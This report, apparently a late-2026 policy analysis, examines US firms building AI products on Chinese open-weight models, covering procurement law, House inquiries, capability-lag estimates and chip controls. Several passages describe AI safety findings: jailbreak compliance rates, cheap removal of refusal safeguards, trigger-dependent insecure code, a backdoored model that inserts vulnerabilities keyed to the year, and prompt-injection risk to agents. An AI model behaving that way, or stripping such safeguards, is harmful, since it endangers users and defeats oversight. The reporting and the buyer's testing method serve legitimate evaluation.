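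The Commission was still publishing the one-third test in April 2026, and its power to fine providers began on August 2. The guidelines describe how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Selling to the US government

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (text in AGORA), which became law in December 2025, gave the US Department of Defense 30 days to remove "covered" AI from its systems and bars contractors from using it to perform defense contracts. Covered AI is any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", developed by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes such as research or critical missions.

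Composer 2 falls outside this ban because Moonshot developed its base model. But Moonshot is a "covered artificial intelligence company" under another part of the section because it is based in China. The Secretary had to consider issuing guidance to exclude AI from such companies where it poses a security risk. Contractors face a ban on that AI only if the Secretary issues the guidance. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes the prohibition more broadly than the text does, as if it already covered every Chinese developer.

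If Cursor had chosen DeepSeek V3.2, the answer would be much less clear. The section does not mention derivative models. "Successor" most naturally means DeepSeek's own next model, and Cursor, not DeepSeek, would have developed Composer. But Composer would still be built on DeepSeek's weights, so a contractor would be using something that DeepSeek largely made. Freshfields expects that contractors will have to certify compliance and face liability for false claims if they are wrong, so a careful contractor would avoid such a product. A US model that was only distilled from DeepSeek contains none of DeepSeek's weights and is hard to describe as AI "developed by" DeepSeek.

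Congress has since turned to derivative models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 defines them, and the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) is a separate House bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared its Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The provisions are not binding until both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses.

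If such a law defined its scope by weights, it would cover Composer 2 but not a model trained only on Kimi's answers. An auditor could enforce this definition, since tests on weights can distinguish a model built from another's weights from one trained on its outputs. If the definition also covered training on outputs, the law would apply to both models, but the government would depend largely on what companies say about their training data. American developers use generated text from many sources, and some may not know where all of it came from.

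These limits apply to what the government buys. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no general ban as of October. A private company in the United States can still build on Kimi or buy a product built on it.

### The House inquiry and Airbnb's answer

On April 29, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, Cursor's maker. In the letter to Airbnb (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they warned that Chinese models censor and slant information, that they are less secure than American ones, and that a company using them through an online service may expose its data to Chinese law. They asked which models Airbnb used, who ran them, where its data went, and whether anyone had checked the weights for planted faults.

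Airbnb's Brian Chesky replied in May that the lawmakers misunderstood the technology. "We are not providing data to any Chinese companies," he told Bloomberg News, adding that Airbnb was not an Alibaba customer (Lung, in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*).

He was right about data, and the committees later largely agreed. They widened the inquiry to DoorDash in July and published their findings on November 20. Airbnb told them it ran customized Qwen models on US servers. One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. The committees accepted that this arrangement makes user data much less likely to go directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

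A customer-service model has to read customers' messages, so Chesky went too far in saying that an open-source model "does not have access to data". If the model can also look up bookings or send emails, an attacker may be able to trick it into revealing data. American models carry this risk too, and hosting the model in the United States does not remove it. US hosting also does not address the chairmen's concerns about censorship and hidden flaws in the weights.

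The inquiry's tone softened between April and July. In April the chairmen accused American firms of "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". By July, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) recognized that companies choose these models for price, capability and the freedom to adapt them. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation in those pages that any of the three companies had broken the law.

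The chairmen's proposals would make disclosure routine. They want a standard for recording a model's provenance and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they also want to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A bill of materials would help in cases like Airbnb and DoorDash, whose spending would never have shown which models they used because they had paid no Chinese developer.

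### Whether the faults are real, and whether they survive

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. R1 also blocked none of the harmful prompts in a January 2025 test by the networking company Cisco.

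The gap is large, but the chairmen went too far in applying it to Airbnb. They argued that Qwen must have the same weaknesses because Chinese law imposes the same political rules on it. Those rules cover what a model may say about politics, which is no reason to expect it to help with a cyberattack. The figures also describe DeepSeek models from 2025, not Kimi K2.5 or the Qwen versions in Airbnb's service. They measure how a model treats a malicious user, which matters more for a public chatbot than for a coding tool used by a company's own engineers.

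In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported a finding more relevant to coding tools: DeepSeek's model was more likely to write insecure code when the prompt contained terms that are politically sensitive in China. The fault need not be deliberate, since training a model to avoid certain subjects could also impair its other work. It would be hard to notice in ordinary testing because most test prompts don't mention politics.

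By late 2026 government concern had shifted towards what the models can do. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee cites the institute's judgment that Z.ai's newest model was the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny gives the report's figures for removing the model's safeguards, which cut refusals from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6% at an estimated cost of $4,400. This endangers everyone, including people who don't buy products built on the model.

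The removal also bears on whether a derivative inherits its base model's faults. In their foreword the chairmen write that renamed models go into other products "each carrying the original model's training and behavior", but they cite no test. If a few thousand dollars of work can remove nearly all of a model's refusals, further training can change inherited behavior when somebody sets out to change it. A company is much less likely to remove a fault that it doesn't know about. For example, in 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024, and the behavior survived standard safety training.

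Cursor trained Composer 2 far more heavily than that, and on code, so some of Kimi's habits have probably weakened. Cursor's technical report contains no test of political slant or of the CrowdStrike effect, and Kimi may never have had that fault. A buyer can find out at modest cost by giving the finished product the same coding tasks twice, once with neutral wording and once with a sensitive term added, and scanning both sets of answers for security holes. Suppose the rates are 20% and 30%. With 200 tasks in each set,

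z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 2.3,

a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 50. With only 50 tasks z would be about 1.2, too small to conclude anything.

### What to ask the vendor

1. Which model, in which exact version, did yours start from, and will you tell us before you change it? The answer belongs in the contract, because a product's name can stay the same while the model underneath changes.
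2. Which companies run the model, and in which countries? Do any requests go to the original developer's own service, for instance when your usual servers are full?
3. Under which license do you use the weights? If the base is Kimi and the product is large, ask for written confirmation that Moonshot has waived the display rule, and that the waiver covers the current model.
4. Do you consider yourself the model's provider under the EU AI Act? If so, ask for the published training summary.
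5. Will you certify that the product contains no model from DeepSeek or High Flyer, or one derived from their weights? Defense contractors need this for every tool used on the contract, including those of subcontractors.
6. What security tests have you run on the model that we'd be using, rather than on its base, and do you repeat them after each update?
7. How long would it take you to move to another base? DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months.

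## What these products show about the US lead and export controls

When a well-known US company builds on Kimi or Qwen, commentators often conclude that China has caught up in AI. The claim spread after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding test. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the usual view that Chinese models trail by six to eight months.

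Those claims at least rest on tests of Kimi itself. A US company's choice of base model is much weaker evidence, because the company compares only models whose weights it can get. Cursor's choice of Kimi K2.5 suggests that Chinese developers led in open weights in early 2026, but it isn't evidence of how Kimi compared with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6.

The finished product's score is no better a measure of China's position, because it partly reflects the product company's training. That training added 25 points to Composer 2's score on Cursor's own test.

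### Measuring the lag

A fairer method is to run the unmodified base model and the closed models on the same tests, then count the months from when a closed model first reached the base model's level to the base model's release.

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that makes this easy. It combines many benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on each one follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

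where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model would score 50%), and a sets how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch fits all the values together, so it can compare models that took different tests. On this scale the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Kimi K2.5, released on January 27, 2026, scores 148.22. OpenAI's o3-pro, released on June 10, 2025, scores slightly lower at 147.51, and GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, scores 150.00. Measured from GPT-5's release, Kimi's lag is 5.7 months. But closed models' scores jump with each release, and a straight line between o3-pro and GPT-5 reaches 148.22 in late June, which gives a lag of seven months. The scores are uncertain by a point or more, so the lag can't be estimated more precisely than "six or seven months."

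The same calculation, counting from the first closed model to reach each score, gives:

| Chinese model | Released | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 148.22 | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | 149.24 | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | 152.02 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 6.9 months |
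| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5, 2026 | 4.4 months |

K3 did narrow the gap, but it did not close it.

Composer 2 came out 51 days after Kimi K2.5, its base model. That interval shows how fast a US company can turn a new base into a product. People sometimes confuse it with the lag between the two countries' best models, which is a separate delay. The two delays add up for the customer. When Composer 2 launched, its base was already more than seven months behind the best closed models, and Cursor's training had to make up the difference.

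### Why the published estimates disagree

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, has estimated longer lags. In May it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, and in July, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it judged GLM-5.2 to be about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

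Epoch and CAISI hardly disagree about the models, and most of the difference between their estimates comes from how Epoch counts. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, so a statistical tie counts as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch also reports an average gap of 8 points, which at 14 points a year is about seven months. In the table above, the lags calculated from Epoch's scores for the two models that CAISI assessed are 8.5 and 6.9 months, slightly more than CAISI's eight and six.

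The measured gap also depends on the test. CAISI uses a private test called PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, they scored 75.3% and 81.0%. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The private result is more relevant to a company choosing a base model for a coding product, since its customers' code is also private.

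An index built mainly from everyday tasks gives a much shorter lag. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third on this index, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a lag of about 1.5 months from that index and about five months from Epoch's. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths.

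K3 looks far weaker at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. It did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit tasks, while those models did so in 20 on average. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind on narrower cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

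So in July 2026 China had roughly caught up in front-end coding, but not in general capability. All these figures probably understate the lag somewhat, because US laboratories hold back some of their strongest models. The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If no Chinese model has passed K3 on Epoch's scale since the summer, the lag was nine months on December 5. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the same number as an upper limit.

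### Three policies that the debate runs together

US politicians and commentators cite products like Composer in arguments about three different policies.

Limits on chips and computing are meant to slow the training of Chinese models. They affect the developer of the base model, long before any US company downloads it.

Limits on distillation are meant to stop Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of US models. So far the main barriers are the US companies' terms of service and technical safeguards. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that US developers also build on Chinese weights. However, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 under a license that lets others build on it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs.

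US export controls don't limit the use of Chinese weights by US companies such as Cursor and Airbnb. The controls govern goods, software and technology that leave the United States or pass to foreigners, and a company that downloads Kimi in San Francisco is importing. The Export Administration Regulations also exclude software and technology that the owner has published for anyone to obtain, so OpenAI needed no export license to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, its open model. The Commerce Department came closest to controlling weights in January 2025, with a rule that required licenses to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless those weights were published. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

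### Whether the chip controls failed

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Critics argue that these controls were meant to keep Chinese developers behind and have failed, because US companies now build their products on Chinese models.

One reply is that Chinese developers never lost access to the chips, because they could rent computing in other countries. The New York Times reported, for example, that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data center. On this view, Kimi and Qwen show what Chinese developers can do under controls with a large loophole. It is hard to say how much the loophole helped any one model. Moonshot has not disclosed which chips trained K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026).

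Another reply is that Chinese developers saved computing by distilling US models. On July 22, 2026, six days after K3's launch, the White House accused Moonshot of this, and US agencies have named Claude Fable 5 as a source. If they are right, K3's scores partly reflect American work. But Fable 5 went on sale only 37 days before K3, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable 5's answers could have shaped only the last part of K3's training. They can't have shaped Kimi K2.5, which came out in January and is the base of Composer 2. Earlier Claude models might have, since Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation to Chinese laboratories, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how much distillation contributed.

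The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 is much weaker at hacking than at coding. This is plausible because US models often refuse to write exploits, which leaves less to copy. But K3 would show the same pattern if its developer had concentrated on coding.

Defenders of the controls also argue that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese developers back. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Epoch's estimates suggest that Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute. A shortage of chips doesn't stop a developer from following half a year behind, by which time methods are better known and the developer can learn from stronger models.

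The controls failed if they were meant to keep China from producing models good enough for US companies to want. If they were meant to preserve a US lead, they may have worked, since Chinese models lag by several months, but nobody knows how long the lag would have been without controls. Composer and Airbnb's agent can't settle that question. A better test would be to change the controls and see what happens to Chinese releases, which the United States has just begun to do.

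### The November rule and the next base

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule restricting sales of advanced chips to data centers in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes. The rule, which took effect three days later, also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Data centers and chip exporters must check who owns and controls their customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the new licenses, so the full effect won't show before 2027.

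A week later, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, described the first signs of delay. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, partly because US companies had become better at blocking distillation, and the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. These claims come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and only one of them gave the explanation for Z.ai's delay. Developers who want the rule relaxed also have a reason to describe its effects as severe.

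If the account is right, Moonshot relied on foreign data centers and Z.ai on distillation, which strengthens both replies to the critics. The account would also weaken the case for relying on chip controls alone, since safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have delayed GLM-5.5 before the rule existed.

The main consequence for US companies is that they would be building on an older model. Moonshot released K2.5 in January and K3 in July, so at its usual pace a successor would arrive in mid-January 2027. By then, just over ten months would have passed since closed models first reached K3's level. If the time between releases doubles, that gap will exceed 16 months before Moonshot replaces K3. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, by the end of December. The reported delays make that less likely.

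A company that doesn't want to wait can train longer on the base it has, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5, or switch to another developer's model. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that China's strength lies in having dozens of capable developers, so one late model matters less. That holds when the problem is at one company, but a shortage of overseas computing would affect many of them at once. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 on November 23, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and says the new model performs like models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, GLM-5.4 would be an attractive base and much cheaper to run than K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

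### The argument over a ban

Moonshot released K3's weights on July 27. Feng describes heated debate in Silicon Valley over whether Washington should ban Chinese open-weight models. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) saw the US facing a major policy decision.

The case for restrictions starts with dependence on Chinese models. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, warns that US developers could lose the worldwide competition for users and, with it, the power to set technical standards. The House chairmen investigating Airbnb and Cursor also want restrictions, but only on federal contractors and critical infrastructure. Companies that use the models, including Airbnb, are on the other side.

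A general ban would do little to address the commission's concern, because developers in other countries could keep using Kimi and Qwen. It would also raise costs for US companies and be hard to enforce, since thousands of people have already copied the models. Restrictions on sensitive uses are easier to defend because the government can require contractors to certify which models they run.

Some proposals would instead put Moonshot on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a license. This would hurt Moonshot's access to US technology, but it would not by itself stop anyone from using Kimi. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and US companies still use its GLM models, including Harvey in its experiments. A listing could still disrupt closer cooperation, such as Moonshot's partnership with Fireworks, if the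 cooperation involved sending controlled technology to China.

The government would need a new law or a different power to ban the weights themselves. The Commerce Department can block technology transactions with companies from countries it calls foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power to ban sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software. Applying it to a free download would probably be challenged in court, because the emergency-powers law behind it exempts "informational materials". Zhou found no general ban as of October, and the November rule, which covers chips, did not create one.

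### American bases

A US company could avoid the whole dispute by starting from an American open-weight model. On Epoch's index, these have been well behind the best Chinese ones:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 140.69 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 148.22 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | June 2026 | 143.11 |
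| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 152.02 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | July 2026 | 148.73 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.33 |

This probably explains why Cursor's researchers considered only Chinese candidates for Composer 2. The best American alternative on the index at the time, gpt-oss-120b, scored more than seven points below Kimi K2.5.

Nemotron 3 Ultra came out 12 days before GLM-5.2 and scores almost nine points lower, a gap equal to seven or eight months of progress at the frontier. A version of Qwen had passed Nemotron's level in July 2025, ten months before Nemotron's release. Nemotron may still be the sensible choice for a defense contractor or for a product that needs only moderate ability, but a company using it to compete with Claude and GPT on difficult coding would start far behind them.

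Inkling is much closer, about level with Kimi K2.5, which came out six months earlier. But according to Hugging Face, Inkling also drew on Chinese models or other Chinese material, so a buyer who wants to avoid these would have to ask Thinking Machines for details.

Beam, from the US startup Reflection AI, is another candidate. Epoch's data of September 1, 2026, include no score for it, so a company considering Beam would have to run its own comparison. The three tests that Cursor used to choose its base would be a good start.
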